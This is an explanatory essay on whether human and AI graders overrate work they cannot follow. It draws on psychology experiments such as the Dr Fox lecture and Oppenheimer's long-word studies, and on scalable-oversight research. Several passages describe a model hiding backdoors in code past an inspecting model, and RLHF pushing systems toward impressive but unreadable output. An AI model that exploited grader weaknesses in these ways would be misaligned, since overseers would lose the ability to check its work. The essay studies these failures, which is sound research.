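# When evaluators mistake incomprehensible AI output for competence

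## What it means to judge work one cannot follow

AI systems now write programs, proofs and research papers that the people checking them often cannot follow, but a person or another AI system still has to grade the work. Psychologists studied similar situations long before language models existed, using obscure lectures and needlessly long words. AI researchers study the problem because much of the training and supervision of AI depends on grades. Both groups want to know whether work can get a better grade than it deserves because it is hard to follow.

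A grader can be in the same position as a senior mathematician who, in October 2026, tried to read an AI-written manuscript on a favourite problem of his. It was one of 722 that OpenAI had just published on 372 open problems in mathematics. He found it so unintelligible that, had it reached him as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin", his colleague Melissa Lee recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

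He was free to stop reading. If he had been required to give a grade, a low one might have buried a correct proof and a high one might have passed a wrong one, and the text would have given him little help in choosing. Text this hard to follow can be wrong or correct. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error broke an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. That proof is correct, since it is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but it is close to unreadable. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand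 the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes millions of lines of code and an unreleased written version of about 60,000 pages.

One response to work one cannot follow is to decline to grade it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, hold that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their own work, so a proof nobody can read has not yet earned belief. On that view, declining to grade an unreadable manuscript is the honest response. Most people who evaluate AI output cannot decline, because they have to give a score or choose between two answers.

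Programmers are in a similar position. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote one OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and another who sees no real choice but to have a second copy of the model read the first one's code. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before AI writes anything beyond an expert's understanding. That is a somewhat different problem, because reviewers would miss errors by not reading the code rather than by being impressed by its difficulty.

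### The terms

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems. The term's meaning has shifted a little, from a problem of supervisors' limited time to one of their limited ability. As Bodkin and colleagues recount, Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for making good use of limited human supervision in training. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were using it for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, compares this to a student grading the teacher's solution. Most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's arithmetic, but few can spot one in doctoral mathematics.

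The overseer can also be an AI system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a chain of weaker AI systems would succeed in supervising stronger ones. They expressed capability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. With a 400-point gap between the first overseer and the system at the end of the chain, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate, where AI systems argue before a judge, and 10% when the task was to find a flaw that another model had hidden in a program. Because these figures come from simplified games, they are better evidence of how much the task matters than of the odds in any real laboratory.

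*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People cannot rate all the outputs that training generates, so developers usually build a *reward model*, a second model that learns from a sample of human ratings to predict how people would rate an output, and use its predictions as the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that RLHF relies on people evaluating outputs that may come to exceed human understanding. If raters overrate impressive-looking text, a reward model that predicts their ratings accurately will overrate it too, and training will push the original model towards producing it.

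An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to rate or compare outputs. The words "judge" and "evaluator" here cover both people and models. Huyen ranks LLM judges among the most common ways of evaluating AI products, mainly because they are fast. A person may need hours to read a book before grading a summary of it, while a model needs seconds. But a fast judge may not have followed the text. Lee gave the OpenAI manuscripts to one of the company's own chatbots, which described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". That harsh grade alone doesn't show whether the mathematics is correct.

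*Legibility* means how easily a given judge can follow and check an output. Researchers measure it by the judge's accuracy and speed. It depends on both the text and the reader. Alpöge's proof, for example, is almost illegible to mathematicians, though it is perfectly legible to the Lean checker.

The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as correct. If 90 of 100 programs work and a judge approves all 100, the judge is right 90% of the time but has a false positive rate of 100%. High overall accuracy can therefore hide the failure that matters for supervision, which is accepting wrong outputs.

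### Three ways for difficulty to raise a grade

There are three ways a hard piece of work can get a better grade than it deserves. They are easy to confuse because the grade looks the same in each.

The judge may have given *credit for difficulty*, rating the text higher because it was beyond them. They may think, or feel, that anything this hard to follow must be good. Meaningless text isolates this effect best because it has no merit to reward and no true claim that a reader might dimly recognise. If readers rate impressive nonsense above a plain passage, the difficulty probably raised the rating, provided the two passages are alike in length and polish and no impressive name is attached.

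An *undetected error* is a wrong output that the judge accepted because its difficulty hid the mistake. This can happen even when the output doesn't impress the judge. A reviewer who finds a manuscript tedious can still miss a flipped sign. Measuring these errors means comparing the false positive rate on hard and easy outputs, which requires knowing independently which outputs are wrong. Engels and colleagues had one model plant a backdoor in a program, so that the program still passed its original tests but failed on one chosen input, and had a second model inspect the code. Stronger models produced working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the inspector. However, the backdoors were short and often obvious to people.

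A judge may accept a wrong answer because they missed the error or because they gave the work credit for being difficult. Both raise the false positive rate, so to tell them apart it helps to look at how often the judge accepts correct answers too. Credit for difficulty should raise acceptance of hard work whether it is right or wrong. If the judge has only lost the ability to see mistakes, they will accept more wrong answers, but there is no particular reason for acceptance of correct ones to rise.

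*Deference to the source* is acceptance based on who or what produced the work. It can be tested by changing the author's name, keeping every word the same, and seeing whether the judgment changes. Psychologists have done this with simple claims. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments*, a paper on trust and truth, reports that people in the studies it reviewed consistently judged a statement truer when it came from an expert than when the identical statement came from a less credible source.

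The name alone changed the judgment. Relying on a name can be sensible, as when a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis. Difficulty matters because a judge who can check the work needs the name less. An experimenter can test whether the name has more influence when the text is hard by swapping names on an easy and a hard version of the same work.

### Two opposite predictions

Psychology offers a good reason to expect people to rate hard text poorly. *Processing fluency* is the felt ease of reading or understanding something, and people use it as a cue to truth and quality. *Illusory implications* summarises research showing that people tend to judge things more favourably when thinking about them is easy, and that they rate statements as truer after earlier exposure has made those statements easier to process. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which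 participants read true and false statements printed in black or yellow on white. Participants judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the yellow ones at chance. Ease of reading seems to have made the black statements more believable, so a judge who works this way should mark the unreadable proof down.

The contrary prediction is that readers may take difficulty as a sign of expertise, because they have learned that experts are often hard to follow. Yang-Hui He, a mathematician who works with AI, worried about something close to this after a 2025 meeting where thirty mathematicians tried to devise problems that would defeat OpenAI's model o4-mini. In Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, he said the model had mastered "proof by intimidation". This is one mathematician's impression, and his complaint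 was mostly about the model's confident tone, not the difficulty of following it.

The two predictions may both hold, for different kinds of difficulty. Much plausibly depends on what the reader thinks made the text hard. Readers who struggle with a dense proof may conclude that the author knows more than they do, but they wouldn't conclude this from a text that was hard to read because the ink was yellow.

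### When incomprehension is evidence

Being impressed by work one cannot follow is sometimes good reasoning. A short calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows when.

Take a judge who thinks it 50% likely that a certain AI system is competent. From experience, the judge finds the work of competent systems unreadable 60% of the time and the work of incompetent ones unreadable 20% of the time. (Incompetent work is often wrong in ways that are easy to see.) Now an unreadable piece of work arrives. The probability that the system is competent becomes

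(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%.

If half of 100 systems are competent, and 30 of the competent ones and 10 of the incompetent ones hand in something unreadable, then 30 of the 40 unreadable pieces come from competent systems. A judge who cannot understand a piece can therefore still infer that the system behind it is 75% likely to be competent, up from 50%.

Now let the incompetent systems change. If their work also becomes unreadable 60% of the time, the sum is 0.30 ÷ 0.60, and the estimate returns to 50%. If it becomes unreadable 90% of the time, the sum is 0.30 ÷ 0.75, and the estimate falls to 40%. Readable work changes its meaning as well, in the other direction:

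| Incompetent work that is unreadable | Chance of competence after unreadable work | Chance of competence after readable work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 80% |

Competent systems behave the same way in all three rows. The rows differ in how often incompetent systems produce output the judge cannot read, and the judge may have no way of noticing this change. In the last row, a judge who still relies on the old experience will keep estimating 75% when the right figure is 40%.

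There are two fairly obvious ways to get from the top row to the bottom one. A system with nothing to say can become able to produce dense, technical prose as easily as any other. Or training can reward difficulty. If raters give higher marks to work they cannot follow, RLHF will push systems towards such work whether or not the systems are competent, and the raters' rule, which was sound when they adopted it, will become less reliable because they used it.

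The calculation is also limited because it gives the chance that the *system* is competent, while the judge usually has to grade one particular output. Competent systems make mistakes, quite possibly more on the hard problems where their work is least readable. A judge who is right about the system's competence could therefore still be wrong to approve the proof.

Something like the shift in the table seems to have happened in scientific writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed preprints from three large repositories, using an algorithm to identify those probably written with a language model's help. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough sign of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication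 among papers without AI help, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

The study is correlational, its detection of AI use is imperfect, and word and sentence length are a crude measure of whether a reader could follow the argument. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. But they measured quality by reviewers' verdicts, and those reviewers marked the complex AI-assisted papers down, so the disguise cannot have worked very well on them. The finding is better evidence that complexity is no longer a useful sign of merit than that expert readers are still fooled by it. Kusumegi and colleagues suspect that editors who can no longer rely on the writing will turn to the author's reputation and institution, which would replace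 credit for difficulty with deference to the source.

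## A meaningless lecture and a meaningless equation

In 1970, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to give a lecture from a nonsensical script and asked his audience to rate him. They wanted to know whether student ratings of teachers mean anything. People usually cite their experiment, published in 1973, for the claim that obscurity impresses.

### The Dr Fox lecture

The actor, Michael Fox, knew nothing about his subject, "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Game theory is the mathematics of strategic choice. According to the magazine *Significance*, he was introduced to the audience as Dr Myron L. Fox of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, a pupil of the mathematician John von Neumann and an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. His script borrowed phrases from a *Scientific American* article on game theory without their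 meaning. It also included double talk, false logic, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, according to Armstrong (1980), *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*. Fox spoke for an hour and then took questions for half an hour.

The first audience was at a training conference, and the researchers later showed a film of the talk to two more groups. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, a forum post, lists 11 people at the conference, 11 mental health educators, and 33 educators and administrators on a graduate course in educational philosophy. Most of these 55 people had some professional interest in teaching.

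Afterwards they answered yes/no questions about whether the speaker had dwelt on the obvious, seemed interested in his subject, presented it in an interesting way and stimulated their thinking. *Significance* reports that everyone at the first lecture said he had stimulated their thinking, 90% found his material well organised, and 90% found it interestingly presented. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) reports that all three audiences gave more favourable answers than unfavourable ones, and that nobody realised the lecture was meaningless.

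Most of those answers were reasonable. Fox was lively and funny, and he did seem interested. He may also have stimulated some thinking, even if people were only trying to work out what he meant. The researchers did not ask whether people had understood the lecture or what they had learned from it, yet they concluded that satisfaction with learning may be little more than an illusion of having learned.

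The experiment also had no control group, so the researchers could not tell whether the nonsense raised the ratings, lowered them or made no difference. To find out, they would have needed the same actor to give an equally lively talk that made sense. Every audience heard the flattering introduction, so the researchers could not tell how much deference to a supposed authority affected the ratings either.

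The audience also probably did not find the lecture difficult, since Armstrong says they thought it was clear. People who think they understand a talk cannot be giving the speaker credit for being hard to understand, so the lecture is poor evidence for the effect it made famous. It is a better example of undetected error, because the audience apparently accepted contradictions without noticing them. Even then, Fox's charm may have hidden the contradictions as much as the technical language did.

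### Lively lectures with little in them

Ware and a colleague, Reed Williams, later ran experiments that included the missing comparison. Strømsø (2016) describes their design in *Forførende entusiasme* ("Seductive enthusiasm"), a Norwegian review of forty years of this research. The same actor recorded six lectures on one medical topic, delivering each of three scripts in both a lively and a flat way. The scripts covered many, some or few of the relevant points, and irrelevant details and anecdotes filled the time in the thinner ones.

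In the first of these experiments, 207 students rated a lecture and then took a 26-item test, according to an abstract reproduced by Discover. Students who saw the flat delivery gave lower ratings to lectures with less content. Those who saw the lively delivery rated the lectures about equally regardless of content, although they learned less from the ones with less content. A lively delivery can evidently hide a lack of substance. But a lecture with little content and many anecdotes is probably easier to follow than one with more content, so these experiments don't test whether people are impressed by material they find difficult.

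Their results also depended on what the researchers asked and what the students stood to gain. In 1982 Marsh and Ware reanalysed the data and broke the single overall score into at least five parts. Liveliness then affected only the ratings of the speaker's enthusiasm, while ratings of his knowledge depended on what the lecture contained. Among students who knew beforehand that they would earn money for correct test answers, only content mattered. Perry, Abrami and Leventhal complicated this finding with an experiment that used a real professor and extra course credit. The effect appeared in one of their four groups, whose members could earn the credit but had not studied the material handed out to them.

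Abrami, Leventhal and Perry then pooled twelve experiments of this kind. Liveliness had a substantial effect on ratings and a much smaller one on learning, while content affected learning much more than ratings. People who rate AI answers often give a single overall score, the kind of judgment that liveliness swayed most.

### Did anyone think they had learned something?

Four decades after the original paper, Peer and Babad repeated the experiment with university students, using the original video and questionnaire. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), they also made a series of changes to see whether the good ratings would disappear. According to Kurtz (2014) in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, they dropped the flattering introduction, replaced yes/no answers with six-point scales, and reworded positive questions as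 negative ones in case people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states. They also warned some students about that tendency. The students still rated Dr Fox favourably.

The most important result for deference is that Fox received good ratings even without the introduction that gave his invented credentials, though a confident man giving a lecture has some authority however he is introduced.

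Peer and Babad also added a question about whether the students had learned anything. Most said no, and Peer and Babad concluded that the lecture had entertained the students without seducing them into believing they had learned. Kurtz writes that "almost all" had learned nothing, but Strømsø, who looked more closely at the results, found that about 30% thought they had learned something, a large minority for a lecture without content. The lecturer may not have caused this, however. Strømsø points out that students are generally poor judges of their own learning and usually overestimate it, so some of them might have said the same after a dull lecture.

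FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists Peer and Babad's study as the only replication of the 1973 study and records its outcome as "mixed". That seems fair, because the good ratings replicated every time but the claim that made them alarming mostly did not. Peer and Babad changed the introduction, the questions and the audience but used the same film, so they could not show whether a sensible lecture would have scored higher or lower.

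The study's reputation is itself a small example of deference to the source. Mikhail Simkin, who studies how scientists cite one another, wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 paper. Of the 48 who replied, five had watched the film. Babad had also cited the paper without watching the film, and Kurtz quotes him as admitting that "viewing the tape changed my opinion about the research".

### An equation from another paper

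An anonymous written text has no charming speaker or flattering introduction. Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) describes how he tested this with 200 American adults recruited through an online labour market, all of whom reported a postgraduate degree and some experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one on food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other on how a prison record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100.

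Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract otherwise mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

Eriksson subtracted each person's rating of the untouched abstract from their rating of the one with the equation. Since half the participants saw the equation on the foraging abstract and half on the prison abstract, a general preference for one paper over the other should roughly cancel out. What remained was an average advantage of 4.7 points for the abstract with the equation. It varied a good deal by field:

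| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect is modest. The equation changed the average rating by a little over a fifth of the standard deviation of individual differences between the two ratings, which was 21 points. The sample of sixteen medical graduates is also too small to show much about medicine, where the true average could easily be eight points higher or lower. The contrast between the first and third rows is better supported, and Eriksson had predicted it.

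The equation is much better evidence than the lecture that readers give credit for difficulty. There was no author to defer to, and undetected error can't explain the result alone. A reader who failed to notice that the sentence was irrelevant had no reason to raise the rating, so something about the sentence must have raised it.

It is less certain why the sentence with the equation raised ratings. A reader who believed it would have thought that the researchers had also built a mathematical model, and more work might reasonably deserve a higher mark. That reader would be giving credit for a contribution that did not exist, which isn't quite the same as giving credit for being baffled. A third version of the abstract, with an equally irrelevant sentence announcing a model in plain words, could have helped to separate the two explanations. If that sentence had raised ratings just as much,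 the unreadable symbols would have had little to do with the increase.

### Management research in plain English

Three decades earlier, the management researcher J. Scott Armstrong had kept the content the same and changed the prose. His "Dr. Fox hypothesis", drawn from the lecture, was that an unintelligible communication from a legitimate source in the reader's own field raises the reader's opinion of the author's competence. Armstrong reasoned that people who have spent time on a paper and learned nothing from it want to justify the time, and can do so by deciding that a paper they could not understand must be a high-level one. The hypothesis combines credit for difficulty with deference, because readers make these excuses only for a source that seems legitimate.

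Armstrong's first test compared ten management journals. He took their published readability scores, which are based on sentence and word length, and asked 20 faculty members to rank or rate the journals' prestige. Harder journals had more prestige, with a correlation of 0.67. Much of this correlation depends on two journals. *Administrative Science Quarterly* had the most prestige and the hardest prose, and *Supervisory Management* had the least prestige and the easiest. Without those two, his figures give a correlation of only about 0.2. Dropping the extremes weakens most correlations, but there were only ten journals to begin with. Armstrong also recognised that prestigious journals may publish more difficult research, which may need more difficult language.

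So he ran a second test. He took the concluding sections of four published papers, one of them his own, and rewrote them in easier prose by cutting unnecessary words, choosing simpler ones and splitting long sentences. For two of the papers he also reversed the process and wrote a harder version. Thirty-two management professors each read one version of every passage, without the names of authors or journals, and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. Their average ratings were as follows:

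| Subject of the passage | Easier version | Original | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping habits and retail growth | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Paying people to answer postal surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | none |
| When to leave a queue | 2.9 | 4.6 | none |

The easier version scored lowest every time. Armstrong's abstract says that readers gave higher ratings to the more difficult passages, but the table only partly supports this, because both of the harder versions scored below the originals. The extra difficulty didn't raise ratings, but it would be rash to conclude that it lowered them. The gaps are small, and with 32 readers spread over three versions, only about ten or eleven people would have seen each.

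The originals came first in all four rows, so another possible explanation is that the professors preferred prose that sounded like a management journal. Armstrong notes that his easy passages were much easier than the easiest journals he had looked at, and a professor might take such prose for the work of an amateur. His editing may also have removed careful qualifications, since he cut mostly adjectives and adverbs, although he saw no change in the content. The passage about queues accounts for more than half of the total gap between the easy versions and the originals, so one poor rewrite could have strongly affected the result.

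Armstrong claimed only "modest support" for his hypothesis. Hartley, Trueman and Meadows later examined the idea that scientists gain prestige by writing obscurely and concluded that the evidence for it was not strong. In a reply, *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals*, Armstrong called their evidence useful, examined some of their conclusions and recommended further research.

His second test largely rules out deference, since the professors did not know who had written the passages. It cannot show whether readers miss errors, because he planted none. It also does not show whether readers give credit for difficulty, because management professors could presumably follow the original passages about management. At most, the test can show that readers penalize unusually plain prose.

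### What expertise did

Expertise seems to have helped people recognize nonsense when it was expertise in the same subject. The people who watched Dr Fox in the 1970s were experienced educators, but that experience did not help them judge a lecture on game theory. Peer and Babad also showed the film to students who had taken a course in game theory, and those students made it clear in conversation that they thought the content was meaningless.

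General research experience did little to make Eriksson's participants skeptical of the equation. It impressed those who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as it impressed those who had read between 10 and 100. Participants trained in mathematics or science, however, gave it no credit. Eriksson cites a similar result from Weisberg and colleagues, who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, while neuroscientists found them no better or even worse.

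Armstrong's professors are a partial exception. Most of them had refereed journal articles, and the passages were from their own field, yet they still marked the plain versions down. But the passages contained no nonsense for them to catch. Armstrong's explanation also implies the opposite of Eriksson's. If people are impressed because they need to excuse their failure to understand, specialists should be the most susceptible, since they have the most to excuse. Eriksson guessed that people are impressed when they lack the skills to check. His data fit that guess better, although he did not test it directly, and people who choose a mathematics degree may differ from others in ways unrelated to their training.

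If Eriksson is right, the experts' ability to see through the nonsense offers limited comfort, because people supervising a system more capable than they are will often lack the knowledge that protected the mathematicians. Evaluators who have the relevant knowledge can still give high marks. The students who knew game theory and thought the lecture meaningless still rated Dr Fox as engaged and entertaining, because the questionnaire covered those qualities.

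## Long words that made writers look less intelligent

When Armstrong put management papers into plainer prose, professors thought less of the research. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer ran a similar experiment with students, who instead rated writers as less intelligent when their prose used longer words.

Oppenheimer (2006) reports in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* that 86.4% of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Nearly two-thirds had used a thesaurus to do this. The strategy has some logic, since people with large vocabularies do tend to be more intelligent, and a reader who assumes that writers are as clear as they can be may conclude that a hard text contains hard ideas. Oppenheimer ran five experiments to test whether the strategy works.

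### Essays, a philosopher and a dissertation

For the first experiment he took excerpts from six personal statements written for graduate programmes in English literature. In the hardest version he replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, wherever there was a suitable one. In a middle version he replaced every third such word. One applicant's phrase "learn to know literature well" became "learn to recognize literature satisfactorily".

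Seventy-one Stanford undergraduates each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how confident they were. Oppenheimer combined the two answers into a score from −7 (confident rejection) to 7 (confident acceptance). The originals averaged 0.67, the middle versions −0.17 and the hardest versions −2.1. He found no sign that long words helped weak essays more than good ones. But there were six essays in three versions each, so only about four people read each text, too few to settle that point.

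A more serious problem is that the students may simply have marked down clumsy writing. In the applicant's sentence, "recognize literature satisfactorily" is harder to read than the original, but it is also worse English and doesn't mean quite the same thing. Oppenheimer designed the next two experiments to deal with this.

In the second experiment, 39 students read one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes and rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. Two independent raters had judged one translation considerably more complex than the other. Students who read the more complex translation rated the author less intelligent, but Oppenheimer concedes that it may just be the worse translation.

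He also told half the students that Descartes had written the paragraph and the other half that the author was anonymous. The name raised the ratings about twice as much as the easier translation did. Students apparently did not defer more to the source when the text was harder, since Descartes's name added 1.8 points to the rating of the easier translation and 1.6 to that of the harder one. But with only ten or so students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

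The third experiment reversed the first by simplifying a text. From 25 sociology dissertation abstracts, Oppenheimer chose the one with the highest proportion of long words and replaced words of nine or more letters with shorter synonyms. The 85 students rated the simplified version's author as more intelligent, which is evidence against the idea that mechanical word replacement itself spoils a text.

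That answers the complaint about clumsy synonyms well, and it also conflicts most directly with Armstrong's result. The readers may explain the difference, since Armstrong's were professors reading about their own field, and Oppenheimer suspected that specialists would react differently from students. Specialists find the jargon easier, and they may take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider.

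### A bad font and a failing printer

The last two experiments kept the wording the same. In one, fifty-one students read the best of the application essays in either Times New Roman or a hard-to-read italic font. Oppenheimer set the instructions and rating scales in the same font as the essay, so that students would think the experimenter, not the applicant, had chosen it. Students who read the italic version still rated the applicant as less intelligent.

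For the fifth experiment, he waited until his department's printer was low on toner and then printed copies of another of the essays. He gave 27 students either a faded, streaky copy or a normal one. This time the students with the bad copy thought the applicant more intelligent. They also leaned towards admission, averaging 2.0 on the scale from −7 to 7, while those with the normal copy leaned against it, averaging −1.8.

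Average ratings of the author's intelligence in the last four experiments were as follows:

| Text | What made it harder | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes, author named | More complex translation | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, author anonymous | More complex translation | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology dissertation | Original long words | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Application essay | Font | 4.5 | 4.0 |
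| Application essay | Low toner | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Oppenheimer attributes these results to processing fluency, or how easily a text can be read. It is hard to judge someone's intelligence from a page of prose, so readers use ease of reading as a stand-in. When a page is hard to read, they blame the writer. If they can see another cause, such as a failing printer, they try to allow for it but overcorrect, and rate the writer as more intelligent than they would have from a clean copy.

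Difficulty raised a rating in the fifth experiment, though probably not because it impressed anyone. Oppenheimer did not test this, but people checking AI work might make a similar correction, judging the work too generously if they blame their struggle on their own lack of training.

Oppenheimer's explanation fits the font experiment less well than it first appears. The five students he interviewed afterwards attributed the font to the experimenter rather than the applicant, so they should have corrected for it, as the students with the faded copies did. Perhaps they thought about the font only when he asked. Oppenheimer thinks people correct for a cause only when it is obvious, but he leaves open how obvious it has to be, so for now his theory can accommodate either result.

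The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper's reputation suggests. Psychologists usually treat a difference as reliable if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The ordinary test counts differences in either direction, and the figures Oppenheimer prints for his first four experiments give about 9%, 6%, 5% and 10% on that test. He reports that all four met the 5% threshold. In the fourth, he counted only differences in the direction he had predicted. The first looks like a mistake, although another test of the same data does meet the threshold. He calls the effect "extremely robust", which is too strong. Still, four weak results that agree are stronger evidence than any one of them alone, provided no unsuccessful experiments went unpublished.

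The later studies closest to his used other texts and other readers, and they don't all agree with him.

### Jargon

Specialist terms can be a bigger obstacle to readers than long synonyms, sometimes stopping them altogether. In an experiment with 650 people, described in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman and colleagues, 2020), jargon made scientific information harder to process, even when the researchers supplied definitions, and reduced people's interest in science. According to Lab Manager's *Jargon Kills Interest in Science*, people who had read jargon said things like "I'm not really good at science" and felt unqualified to join scientific discussions.

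These readers seem to have blamed themselves as well as the text. Even if they thought no better of the author, this could matter for supervision, because people who feel unqualified to discuss a subject are unlikely to challenge a claim about it. But the experiment measured interest and self-image, not whether anyone accepted a false statement.

Other researchers have found that jargon can help. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, set out to reconcile conflicting findings about whether people prefer explanations with jargon. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* reports their nine later experiments, with 6,698 participants. Jargon made explanations harder to understand but sometimes more satisfying, because readers assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in the explanation. Eriksson's irrelevant equation may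 have worked the same way.

One study of AI-written text found the opposite of what Oppenheimer did. David Markowitz compared human-written summaries of papers in the journal PNAS with simpler summaries by a GPT model. PsyPost reports that readers found the AI-written summaries clearer but thought their authors less intelligent. The summaries may have differed in more than simplicity, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the words. It does at least show that clear writing about science can make its author seem less intelligent.

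### Poems that did not make sense

Readers of poetry have made the opposite mistake, taking difficult poems by people for a machine's failures. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five for each poet regardless of quality. That model, released in 2022, is far weaker than current ones, so the experiments are a poor guide to what AI can write now. They are still useful evidence of how people interpret difficulty.

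In one experiment, 1,634 people (Smithsonian Magazine's count) each read five poems by one poet and five imitations by ChatGPT. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) reports that they did slightly worse than chance at telling which were which. In a second experiment, people rated ten of the poems, half of them by ChatGPT, on 14 qualities such as beauty, originality and profundity, and tended to prefer those by ChatGPT.

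Porter and Machery think people liked the AI poems partly because they were easier to follow. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they said "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about the AI ones. PsyPost quotes the researchers' conclusion that readers mistook the complexity of human poems for incoherence generated by AI. Nine in ten participants read poetry a few times a year at most, although those who reported more experience did not guess measurably better.

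Davis, a computer scientist, accepts this explanation of the preference but has a low opinion of the AI poems. He found that a simple rule based on verse form and rhyme would have correctly sorted about 88% of the poems into human and AI. The readers therefore had enough evidence to tell most of the poems apart, but probably had the wrong idea of what AI writing looked like. Davis also notes that the human poems are "rather difficult and spiky", and suspects that readers might have liked Kipling or Robert Frost better. The preference may owe a good deal to the choice of poets.

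A more recent experiment used better models and a form that gives writers less room to be obscure. In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) gave 144 students at Japanese universities haiku from prize-winning human entries and from six AI models. Each student read 12 poems, half of them by one of the models, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each. They were right 49% of the time with GPT-5 and 50% with Gemini 2.5, no better than chance. They did better with three of the four smaller models, reaching 67% with LLaMA-2. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and there is no obvious reason to expect their haiku to be easier to spot.

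The students also rated each haiku on seven qualities, and gave human and AI poems largely similar ratings. But they tended to think the poems they liked were human. Poems that were easier to understand were also slightly more likely to be judged human. This fits Porter and Machery's account, though surprising poems were also slightly more likely to be judged human. Because the students rated the poems and guessed who wrote them at the same time, Oddi and colleagues could not tell whether liking a poem led students to think a person had written it, or the reverse.

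Readers in both studies gave the machine no credit for being hard to follow. They seem to have expected it to write badly, so they took a puzzling line as a sign of bad writing. If the same line had appeared under T. S. Eliot's name, they might well have looked for a meaning in it. Davis recalls a 1920s experiment in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students unsigned poems, and they responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne. George Orwell, writing about it later, was sure that most of those students would have revered the poem if they had known who wrote it.

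### Whether the difficulty seems necessary

Oppenheimer's readers penalised long words and Eriksson's rewarded an equation. The likeliest reason is that they had different beliefs about whether the difficulty was necessary. An applicant has no need to write "satisfactorily" for "well", but people expect mathematics to come in symbols. (The Dr Fox lecture is less useful here, because its audience apparently found it clear.)

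Beliefs about what difficulty means can reverse its effect. *Fluency shapes evaluations* (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, 2025) describes an experiment in which people recalled either four childhood events, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. People told beforehand that trouble remembering means nothing bad happened rated their childhoods as happier after the harder task. Those told that it means something bad did happen rated their childhoods as less happy after the harder task.

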